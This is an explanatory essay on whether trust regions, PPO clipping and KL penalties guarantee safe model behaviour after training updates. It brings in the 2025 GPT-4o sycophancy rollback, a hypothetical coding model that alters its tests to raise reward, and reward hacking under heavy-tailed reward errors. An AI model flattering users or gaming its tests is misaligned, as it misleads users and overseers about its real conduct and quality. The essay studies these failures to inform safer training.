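# Step-size limits in machine learning and whether they guarantee safe behaviour

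## Updates, distances and what would count as a guarantee

Step-size limits restrict how far a machine-learning model's parameters can move during training. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model computes. Training adjusts them in many small steps, and many training methods limit those steps in some way. Trust regions in reinforcement learning keep each new version of a model close to the last one. Clipping cuts oversized gradients (the slopes that steer training) and oversized updates back to a maximum. Locality constraints in model editing protect the answers to unrelated questions, and regularizers in continual learning limit changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Most of these methods exist to keep optimization stable. Researchers and developers sometimes also treat them as protection against unintended changes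 in behaviour, reasoning that a model that behaved acceptably before a small step should still do so afterwards.

In April 2025 a routine update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, which OpenAI had not intended. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter OpenAI statement.

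OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. It later listed among its lessons that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the update.

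OpenAI did not say how far the update had moved the weights or the output probabilities, or whether its training limited either, so the case does not test any particular step-size limit. It does show that a developer can judge a change to be small and be badly wrong about its effect on behaviour, so it is worth asking whether "small" refers to the weights, the output probabilities or the behaviour itself.

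### Where to measure the size of an update

An update is a change Δθ to a model's parameters θ, giving new parameters θ + Δθ. It can be a single training step or a whole round of training like OpenAI's, which runs from supervised fine-tuning (imitating good answers) to reinforcement learning (making highly rated answers more likely). One can measure the size of either in the model's weights, outputs or behaviour.

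The usual measure of how far an update moves the weights is the Euclidean norm ‖Δθ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It takes little compute and needs no test data, but it treats all weights alike. Moving a billion weights by 0.001 each gives a norm of about 32, and so does moving only one weight by 32. We can't tell from the norm which of these changes would alter what the model writes.

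Measuring in the outputs means treating the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or next word a probability, and comparing the probabilities before and after the update on chosen inputs. The most common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the average taken under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It is not a true distance, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. Take a model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time before an update and 90% of the time after it. The divergence is about 0.07 nats if the average runs over the old model's answers and about 0.14 if it runs over the new model's. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,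 a textbook on training language models from human preferences, explains the practical side of this. Averaging over the new model's answers puts a heavy cost on outputs that the old model considered unlikely, and this is the version that developers most often use as a penalty.

Total variation is easier to connect with behaviour. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. It equals the largest amount by which the probability of any set of outputs can differ between the two distributions. In the refusal example it is 0.09, because the chance of a harmful answer has risen from 1% to 10%. The paper uses the relation that total variation squared is at most the KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality tightens this to half the KL divergence. If the divergence on a given input is 0.01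 nats, the probability of any kind of answer can therefore have risen by at most about seven percentage points. A small step does limit changes in behaviour, but the limit weakens quickly as answers get longer, because KL divergence adds up over the words. At 0.01 nats per word, a 500-word answer reaches 5 nats, and the inequality no longer limits the change at all.

The Fisher information matrix F connects the weights with the outputs. To build it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of an output with respect to the weights, multiplies that vector by its own transpose, and averages over inputs and over the outputs that the model itself would produce. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the relation that most of the theory of small steps relies on:

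KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

with an error of third order in the size of the update. To this order the two directions of KL divergence agree. In words, F measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small move in each direction of the weights. Suppose F has the value 100 along one direction and 0.0001 along another. A step of length 0.1 costs half a nat in the sensitive direction and less than a millionth of a nat in the other, though the norm is the same for both.

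The formula is local, and the neglected terms can dominate far from θ. F also depends on the inputs it is averaged over, which matters a good deal for safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate Fisher matrix for each "skill" a developer wants to keep, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers, and averages it over prompts that exercise that skill. The paper proves that the loss of a skill equals the expected KL divergence between the old and new models on those prompts, provided the old model was already optimal for that skill. Those prompts may differ greatly from the ones in the fine-tuning data, so a Fisher matrix computed on mathematics problems does not directly measure how a step affects refusals.

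Finally, one can measure behaviour by running both models on test prompts and comparing the share of harmful requests they refuse, the accuracy of their answers, or a judge's rating of their tone. Behaviour is what people care about, but these measurements cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, as the GPT-4o case shows.

### Limits and guarantees of different kinds

A hard constraint rules out any update beyond a set size. A penalty lowers the training objective as the model moves further away, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. In the usual form, described by Lambert, training maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model, a fixed earlier version. With λ at 0.05, one extra unit of reward can offset the penalty for up to 20 nats of divergence. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) accordingly classes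 regularizers as soft constraints that can reduce forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour) but do not formally guarantee against it.

Limits also differ in which model they measure from. A trust region usually measures each step from the policy just before it, so the permitted region moves with the model, whereas a limit on total distance measures from a fixed model. Under the local formula, KL divergence grows with the square of the displacement, so ten equal steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction put the model about one nat from where it began, ten times the sum of the steps.

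Schulman and colleagues derive their theory for the maximum KL divergence over all states, the situations in which the policy has to act. They found that version impractical because it imposes a constraint at every state, so they limited the average over visited states instead. An average limit may be good enough for optimizing a reward, but it can allow serious damage to safety, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) show with a short proof in *Beyond Average Safety*. They measure damage as the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe answer. Suppose the average drop may not exceed 0.1. An update can leave 95% of safety prompts untouched and cause a drop of 1.9 on the other 5%, making the safe answer nearly seven times less likely there, and the average drop is still only 0.095. Entesari and Fazlyab instead propose a chance constraint, which caps the share of prompts on which the drop exceeds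 a threshold. In their main experiments, the threshold is 0.1 and the permitted share is 5%.

A stability guarantee concerns the training process. For example, the theorem of Schulman and colleagues shows that, under idealized conditions, expected total reward never falls from one policy to the next. If the reward favours flattery, training that satisfies the theorem can produce a steadily more flattering model. A behavioural guarantee concerns the model's conduct, and it has to name the property, the inputs and the probability. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues offer a usable definition. Let φ score how badly a model does on an input, with lower scores better. A training procedure is δ-safe if, whatever new dataset it receives, the updated model's expected φ over a stated distribution of inputs is at most δ. They estimate the expectation from a finite sample, so in practice the bound holds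 with a stated probability. The definition covers even datasets chosen by an adversary, but it limits only the average score, so a model can meet it and still have rare, severe failures unless φ is built to expose them.

### Protection or stability device

Springer and colleagues observe that KL trust regions began as a way to stabilize optimization, and that people working on alignment often interpret them as preventing harmful deviation from a safe reference model. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) still uses the trust region for stability. It prevents overly aggressive updates, which could collapse the range of actions or distort the value estimates that guide training, and keeps the policy where those estimates are reliable. Lambert similarly says that the KL penalty on language models stops them from over-optimizing a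 learned reward. The symptoms of over-optimization he lists are repeated text, sudden changes of language and plausible reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer, none of which would appear in a model that is fluent but sycophantic.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) explicitly treats a step-size limit as protective. It derives a limit on total variation from a safety condition and concludes that the updated policy stays in a safe region if the old policy met the condition. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends conservative updates as one safety practice for AI agents, alongside regression tests, staged rollouts and automatic rollback. *ProSh* (2025) is more sceptical of trust-region methods for safe reinforcement learning. It states that their safety bounds hold only near the current policy and that the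 accuracy of those bounds depends heavily on the size of the region. It adds that the methods do not formally guarantee that an update step is safe, even late in training.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. A limit derived from a safety condition can support a conditional claim about safety. Most trust regions, however, are sized to make training run well, so their size has no particular connection to how much change in behaviour is tolerable.

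### The argument in four premises

One version of the argument from small steps is valid. Suppose that on some input the starting model gives an unacceptable answer with probability p, and that the total variation distance between the starting and final models' answer distributions on that input is at most ε. Then the final model gives an unacceptable answer with probability at most p + ε. This follows from the definition of total variation and needs no theory of neural networks. Showing that a real training method keeps the distance within a useful ε is the difficult part, and it requires four premises.

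1. The method really enforces the limit it names. This can fail even where a proof exists. Entesari and Fazlyab note that their own guarantee assumes exact values for the constraint and its gradient, while actual training estimates both from small random batches. Sampling noise can then push the model over the limit, and they suggest a safety margin to make that less likely.

2. The limited quantity governs behaviour on the inputs that matter. A norm on the weights leaves out the sensitivities that F records, and a KL divergence measured on training prompts may miss a change that shows up on other prompts.

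3. Limits on single steps limit the whole course of training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have to extend their definition to cover a sequence of updates, and they require the model to keep satisfying the property on every earlier task after each one. A limit that starts afresh at each step does not impose this.

4. The starting model was acceptable. In the inequality above, this is the requirement that p be small. Springer and colleagues assume it in a strong form, with a starting model that is optimal for every skill, and they call the assumption idealized. For Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues it follows from the definition: a δ-safe procedure must be safe for every dataset, including an empty one, so no such procedure exists unless the model meets the standard before training begins. If it does, a procedure that never changes the model is trivially δ-safe, and the hard part is to certify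 one that leaves the model room to learn.

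## Trust regions in reinforcement learning

A trust region limits each update to the range in which data from the old policy still give a usable estimate of the new policy's performance. A policy takes an action in each state it reaches and collects rewards. Its return is the total reward it earns on average. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The training algorithm has to estimate whether a changed policy would earn a higher return using only data from the old one.

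The usual estimate of the new policy's return averages the advantages of that policy's actions over the states in the old data. An action's advantage in a state is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice there, assuming the old policy chooses every later action.

The estimate is based on states the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit different ones. Suppose a robot keeps to the middle of a corridor with an open stairwell on its left. Its data contain almost no states near the stairs, so an update that makes it drift slightly to the left barely changes the estimate. Over a hundred steps, however, the drift takes the robot over the edge. Weighting each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it could correct for this, but that weight is a product of one ratio per action. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000,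 so a few runs would dominate the average. Most methods, including the recent *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), therefore keep the estimate based on old states and limit how far the policy may move.

### Conservative Policy Iteration

The idea goes back to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002). A common method at the time was to estimate the value of each state and then switch entirely to the actions that looked best. If the value estimates are off by up to e, the new policy can be worse than the old one by 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the error, so if returns are scaled from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 could lower the return by 0.99.

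Their alternative, Conservative Policy Iteration, mixes the two policies. In every state the new policy follows the apparently better candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Kakade and Langford prove that the return then rises by at least

α/(1 − γ) × [g − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))].

Here g is the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of its average advantage in any single state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the deduction roughly with α², so if g is positive, a small enough α always improves the policy. Kakade and Langford set α to (1 − γ)g/(4R), where R is the largest possible reward, which guarantees a gain of at least g²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the candidate in one action out of 4,000 on average, and the guaranteed gain is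 0.00125.

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because every update adds another policy to the mixture. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of the method yet keeps its step-by-step guarantee with function approximation, where a learned function replaces a table with one entry per state.

### The bound behind TRPO

In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any two stochastic policies. Their bound underlies Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). In the derivation, ε now stands for the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and α for the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state.

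1. The new policy's true return equals the old policy's return plus the discounted sum of advantages along the new policy's own runs. The estimate takes the same sum over the old policy's states, so the error comes entirely from the difference in states.

2. One can run the two policies side by side on shared random numbers so that, in any given state, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α.

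3. The old policy's average advantage in any state is zero by definition. The new policy's average can differ from zero only through the cases in which the two choices differ. Those have probability at most α and contribute at most 2ε each, so the average is at most 2αε in size.

4. By step t the two runs have parted with probability at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. If they have not parted, they are in the same state and the estimate has no error at that step. If they have, the two averages differ by at most 4αε. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).

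5. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives 4α²γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))], which is at most 4α²γε/(1 − γ)².

6. Total variation squared is at most the KL divergence, so the maximum KL divergence over all states can replace α².

The result is

true return ≥ estimated return − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] × maximum KL.

The estimate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one. An error requires at least two departures, so the error shrinks with the square of α. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, the return can never fall, because for an unchanged policy the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals the current return. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from a version of this bound for language models.

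The factor in front of the KL divergence is very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600. Schulman and colleagues used a KL limit of 0.01 in all their experiments, and later work often uses the same limit. At that limit, the theorem allows the true return to be 396 below the estimate. But step 1 already implies that no update can lower the return by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so a bound of 396 rules out nothing. Much of the excess comes from the simplification at the end of step 5. The expression before it gives about 36, which is informative but still allows a loss of more than a third of the maximum. The deduction in the final formula falls below 1 only if the KL divergence stays under about 0.000025 nats in every state.

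Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the factor was impractical because it would make the steps very small. TRPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit, applies the limit to the average KL divergence instead of the maximum, and ignores the error in estimating advantages. With these changes, the theorem motivates the algorithm but no longer applies to it. There is little evidence that the average can replace the maximum. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum version only on a cart-pole balancing task with a six-parameter policy, where it learned somewhat more slowly and the two limits had similar effects.

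TRPO enforces its limit, at least on its samples. It uses the Fisher matrix to find a direction and computes how far the policy can go before the approximate KL divergence reaches 0.01. It then measures the actual divergence and shrinks the step until the limit holds and the estimated return improves. Schulman and colleagues found that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, whereas a version with a fixed penalty instead of the limit never learned to hop or walk forward. Results like these earned TRPO its reputation, and they used steps far larger than the theorem can justify.

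### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, came closest to turning this theory into a claim about safety. Alongside the reward they define one or more costs, such as a charge each time a robot enters a dangerous area, and set a limit d on each expected total cost. Every update maximizes the estimated reward, subject to the estimated cost staying within d and the average KL divergence staying within δ. They prove that the new policy's true expected cost is at most

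d + √(2δ) γε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, measured against the old policy.

The proof uses the average divergence, which is what trust-region algorithms actually limit. It first bounds the error in the estimated cost in terms of the average total variation between the policies, then uses Pinsker's inequality to convert this into KL divergence. The drawback is that the possible overshoot now shrinks only with the square root of the KL limit, δ. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 1 and δ = 0.01, the possible overshoot is about 1,400. Reducing it to 1 would require a δ of about five billionths of a nat.

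The guarantee also requires each update to solve its optimization problem exactly, using true averages over the old policy's states and true cost advantages, but real training estimates both from samples. The problem must also have a solution, which it does if the starting policy is within its cost limits. ε_C depends on the worst state for the new policy, and training may never have visited that state. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep the cost within d itself, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small, and their practical algorithm approximates the looser one. Even a perfect implementation would limit only the expected total of the specified costs, though that may be enough for a robot with a known list of dangerous areas.

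### Ratio clipping in PPO

TRPO's calculations with the Fisher matrix require a lot of computation for large networks. In 2017 Schulman and other researchers introduced a method that requires less, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which became the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO, a popular variant, differs mainly in that it estimates advantages by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

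PPO uses the ratio r, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that took the action. For a language model, an action is a token (a word or part of a word). The objective for each token is the smaller of r × A and r′ × A, where A is the estimated advantage and r′ is r limited to a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. When training on a batch starts, the two policies are the same, so r is 1. If the advantage is positive, the gradient raises the token's probability until r reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability until r reaches 0.8, and is zero below that. After several gradient steps, PPO discards the batch and generates a new one with the latest policy, which becomes the old policy in the new ratios.

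Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not stop the policy from moving. It has no effect on the first gradient step, when every ratio is 1, so only the learning rate and the gradient determine the size of that step. Because all tokens share the same weights, gradient steps that serve other tokens can carry this token's ratio from 1.2 to 2 or 5, and its own term in the objective is equally flat at all three values. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the lack of any corrective signal, because nothing in the objective pulls a token back once it has gone too far in the direction its advantage favours. TRPO, by contrast, would measure the violation and shrink the step.

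The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens that the old policy might produce, but PPO computes the ratio only for the token that was sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A token that rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the range even though 19% of the probability has moved. If that second token were the first word of a refusal, the chance that the model starts its answer differently would have risen from 1% to 20% without triggering the clip.

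### Long answers from language models

Reinforcement learning for language models usually does not discount rewards, so γ is 1 and the original bound becomes infinite. One can derive a similar bound that uses the length of the answer, T tokens, in place of the discount. Here the state is the text so far, and a single reward arrives at the end.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version quickly becomes uninformative as answers get longer. If K is the maximum KL divergence for any single token after any possible preceding text, the estimated improvement in expected reward for an answer of T tokens can be wrong by up to T(T − 1)K. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, this error bound is about 1,677, while the maximum reward is 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a limit of about 0.00000006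 nats per token.

The paper then derives two tighter bounds. The classical argument adds up total variation token by token, so its bound on the gap between the two policies' texts grows in proportion to their length. The Pinsker-Marginal bound adds up KL divergence instead and applies Pinsker's inequality to the sum, so it grows only with the square root of the length. The Mixed bound uses the KL divergence of the whole answer, written S below, which can be much smaller than T × K if the policies differ at only a few tokens.

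| Bound | Largest possible error | With T = 4,096, K = 0.0001, S = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)K | 1,677 |
| Pinsker-Marginal | (4/3) T^(3/2) K | 35.0 |
| Mixed | 2T √(K × S) | 8.2 |

A further, adaptive bound uses the average total variation at each position instead of the worst case, and is never looser than Pinsker-Marginal. The Mixed bound of 8.2 is far below 1,677 but still more than eight times the maximum reward. It also depends on the favourable value of S. If every token diverged by the full 0.0001, S would be 0.41 and the bound about 52. The 2025 paper nonetheless calls its guarantees the first non-vacuous ones for long answers. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Li and colleagues write more modestly that their method "reduces the vacuity of traditional bounds".

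All these bounds concern the error in an estimate of improvement. Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the whole answer gives a much more informative bound. With a reward between 0 and 1, neither the expected reward nor the probability of any kind of answer can change by more than √(S/2), which is 0.07 for S = 0.01 and 0.45 for S = 0.41. So a small divergence over the whole answer does limit how much behaviour can change on the prompts where the divergence is small, even when the theorem about improvement gives no useful bound.

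Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking to deal with the divergence that arises when developers generate answers with one software system, built for speed, and train with another, as they commonly do. Small rounding differences between the systems give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. In models that route each token to a few of many "experts", a rounding difference can switch the expert and change the probabilities sharply. PPO's clip can make this worse, because it does not apply when noise pushes the ratio far above 1.2 while the advantage is negative, and the gradient then grows with the ratio.

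The method compares the generating policy with the current one at every token of every sampled answer. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, training ignores the entire answer. Li and colleagues prove that their bounds hold if the divergence stays below the threshold in every text the model could reach, not only in the sampled ones. They suggest that an acceptance rate above 70% gives reasonable confidence that this condition holds. That seems too generous, because every rejected answer is a reachable text where the condition fails. The check also comes before the gradient step, so it does not measure how far that step moves the model.

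Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. With PPO's clipping, its test score fell rapidly as training went on. Masking with a threshold of 0.05 kept training stable, as did masking by the average divergence with a threshold of 0.001. Doubling either threshold alone led to collapse, but applying both doubled thresholds together worked. The 0.05 threshold is 500 times the divergence in the table. At that threshold, the Pinsker-Marginal bound for a 4,096-token answer is about 2,600, so the theorem does not explain the observed stability.

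### Limiting divergence instead of ratios

Qi and colleagues keep PPO's structure but change the test for dropping a gradient. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), drops a token's gradient only if its ratio has already moved away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours and the divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold. Storing the full probabilities for every token takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is a lower bound on the true total variation. By this measure, the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as 0.19 and the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 as about 0.01.

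Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close to this, but methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates. A method that clipped ratios relative to probabilities recomputed by the training software, instead of those the generating software had used, also collapsed. They then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilize a method without a trust region. In low-scoring answers, blocking updates on tokens whose probability had already dropped by 0.5 or more was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse. The updates blocked at the 0.5 threshold made up at most 0.5% of the total, so averages over all updates would hardly show the problem.

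Yao and colleagues point out that DPPO shares PPO's main weakness, which is that the gradient is zero past the threshold, so the policy can stay outside the region. Their method replaces the cut-off with a quadratic penalty. The gradient shrinks as the probability approaches the threshold, reaches zero there and reverses beyond it, which pushes the policy back. They report more stable and more efficient training across several model sizes and architectures. However, gradients from other tokens can outweigh the reversed gradient, so the penalty does not guarantee that the policy returns to the region.

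*BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) instead calculates a separate clip range for each token from a limit on divergence, which gives rare tokens a wider range and common tokens a narrower one. When a fixed limit of 1.2 applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, a token with probability 0.08 can gain only 0.016 before its gradient disappears. The same limit has no effect on a token with probability above 0.83, because no probability can exceed 1. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, BandPO improved mathematics scores, and training narrowed the variety of the models' answers less.

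The wider range that DPPO allows for rare tokens could help a model learn unusual steps that lead to a correct proof, but it could also make the model more likely to begin answers it has learned not to give. Yao and colleagues plot DPPO with a threshold of 0.2, which would let a token's probability rise from one in 10,000 to one in five before its gradient stopped. Total variation is the right quantity for limiting changes in an average reward, but the ratio that PPO clips is arguably more relevant for an output that is acceptable only because it is extremely rare.

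*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to enforcing an exact limit. It checks the new distribution at every token, and if the KL divergence from the old one exceeds the limit, it replaces the new distribution in the training objective with the closest one inside the limit. The replacement is a weighted geometric average of the old and new probabilities, and a short numerical search finds the weight. To save memory, the method keeps only the most likely tokens, 5 to 10 of which usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability. Unlike clipping, this replacement preserves a gradient for tokens beyond the limit.

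The exact limit applies only to the corrected distribution inside the objective. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own output "may still deviate arbitrarily from the old policy", so they add a penalty that draws the output towards the corrected version. Users get the model without the correction, for which the limit is a penalty and not a hard constraint. TROLL still improved success rates over clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in code generation, and some models trained stably with it where clipping failed altogether.

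### What a valid bound would promise

Even if a method met every condition of the TRPO theorem, the guarantee would cover only the expected value of the measured reward, not behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests. If it starts writing users' passwords to log files, its reward doesn't change and the theorem still holds. If it learns to alter the tests, its reward rises, which is an improvement under the theorem.

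More faithful trust regions do not remove this problem, because they make training raise the reward more dependably, whatever the reward favours. Qi and colleagues also trained models on open-ended conversations, with a second model supplying the reward, and DPPO raised that reward faster and further than GRPO did. In this case the result held up on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of answer quality, where one of the trained models won about 80% of comparisons. If the reward favoured the wrong answers, training this efficiently would produce more of them.

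An expected reward can also hide rare failures, as a limit on average damage can. Kakade and Langford observed in 2002 that the expected return is insensitive to what a policy does in states it seldom reaches, and proposed starting some runs from a broader spread of states. They were worried about missing improvements in those states, but an average over ordinary prompts is just as insensitive to a harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations.

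## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Because a trust region moves along with the policy, developers who want to keep a model near its starting point usually add a KL penalty. The reference model is often a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. If the policy π answers a prompt x with y and earns the reward r(x, y), training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

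Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the weight of the penalty.

### The best policy under the penalty

If the policy could take any form, the best one for each prompt would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Some algebra turns the objective for any policy π into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy and the second is never above zero, so the maximum lies where π equals π*. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, reads the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward supplies evidence about what people prefer.

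An answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose one answer in a million earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of the rare answer by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰ and the probability to 99.8%.

According to Lambert, the first researchers to train language models from human feedback chose a target for the KL divergence and used a controller that raised or lowered the penalty weight β by up to 2% per step to stay near it. Later developers mostly used a small constant β or, for many reasoning models, dropped the penalty.

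The penalty also has to work in code, which is a case of premise 1. Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled answers by taking log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for each one. This estimate is correct on average, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating it directly gives a gradient that averages zero, which leaves the run with no penalty, whatever β is. The error comes from treating the sampled answers as fixed, when a change in the policy also changes which answers it samples. Differentiating a common lower-variance estimate directly does pull the policy back toward π_ref, but combined with a reward it leads to a policy other than π*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with β at 0.1, and those with correct gradients always outperformed the one that differentiates the lower-variance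 estimate directly.

### What a KL budget permits

A penalty sets no fixed limit, but every run ends at some distance from the reference model, and one can calculate how much a rare event could change within that distance. Let an event, such as a response with instructions for making a poison, have probability p under the reference model and q under the new policy. The smallest KL divergence over the whole response that permits this change is

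q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The policy reaches this minimum if it multiplies the probability of every response with the event by one factor, and that of every other response by another factor slightly below 1. For a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, so the total is 0.082 nats.

| New probability | Cost from one in a million (nats) | Cost from one in a billion (nats) |
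|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| Certainty | 13.8 | 20.7 |

The formula uses only the logarithm of the starting probability and multiplies it by q, which is small. Making the event a thousand times rarer at the start therefore less than doubles the penalty for raising its probability to one in a hundred. Averaged over a 500-token response, 0.082 nats is 0.00016 nats per token. In a service that writes a million responses a day, the same change increases the event's frequency from about one a day to 10,000 a day.

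A cap on the probability ratio limits every event by the same factor. If no response may become more than twice as likely as under the reference model, no event can either, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that contain it. A one-in-a-million event can therefore rise to at most two in a million. A policy under this cap can still have a KL divergence of up to log 2, or 0.69 nats. That is more than eight times the 0.082 nats that, without the cap, allowed such an event to become ten thousand times as likely.

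The cap has to apply to the probability ratio of a whole response, because the ratios of single tokens multiply. It also restricts useful learning. If the reference model finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000, a model under a cap of 2 can find it in at most one out of 500. KL divergence is popular partly because it lets a model make rare successes common, but it allows the same increase for rare failures.

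### Errors in the reward

Whether training will use its allowed movement away from the reference model to make rare bad events more likely depends on how the reward errs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Their results depend on the tail of X, meaning how quickly the probability of an error above t falls as t grows. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, and light otherwise.

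If the measured reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Moving a small probability, c/t, onto answers whose reward exceeds t adds roughly c or more to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the reference model's probability of giving an answer whose reward exceeds t. In a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

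Suppose an answer's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, and a policy raises that probability to c/t, with c = 10. When t is 1,000, the policy writes answers with rewards above t 1% of the time, which raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. When t is a million, it writes them once in 100,000 answers and gains the same 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the reward had a light tail of e^(−t), the gain would be about 10 and the divergence about 10 nats in both cases.

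All of this gain can come from the error. If V has a light tail, its average stays near the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem describes a model that scores very well but is no more useful than before, rather than one that does damage. If harm itself has a heavy tail, however, the same proof shows that some policies with almost no KL divergence do unlimited harm on average.

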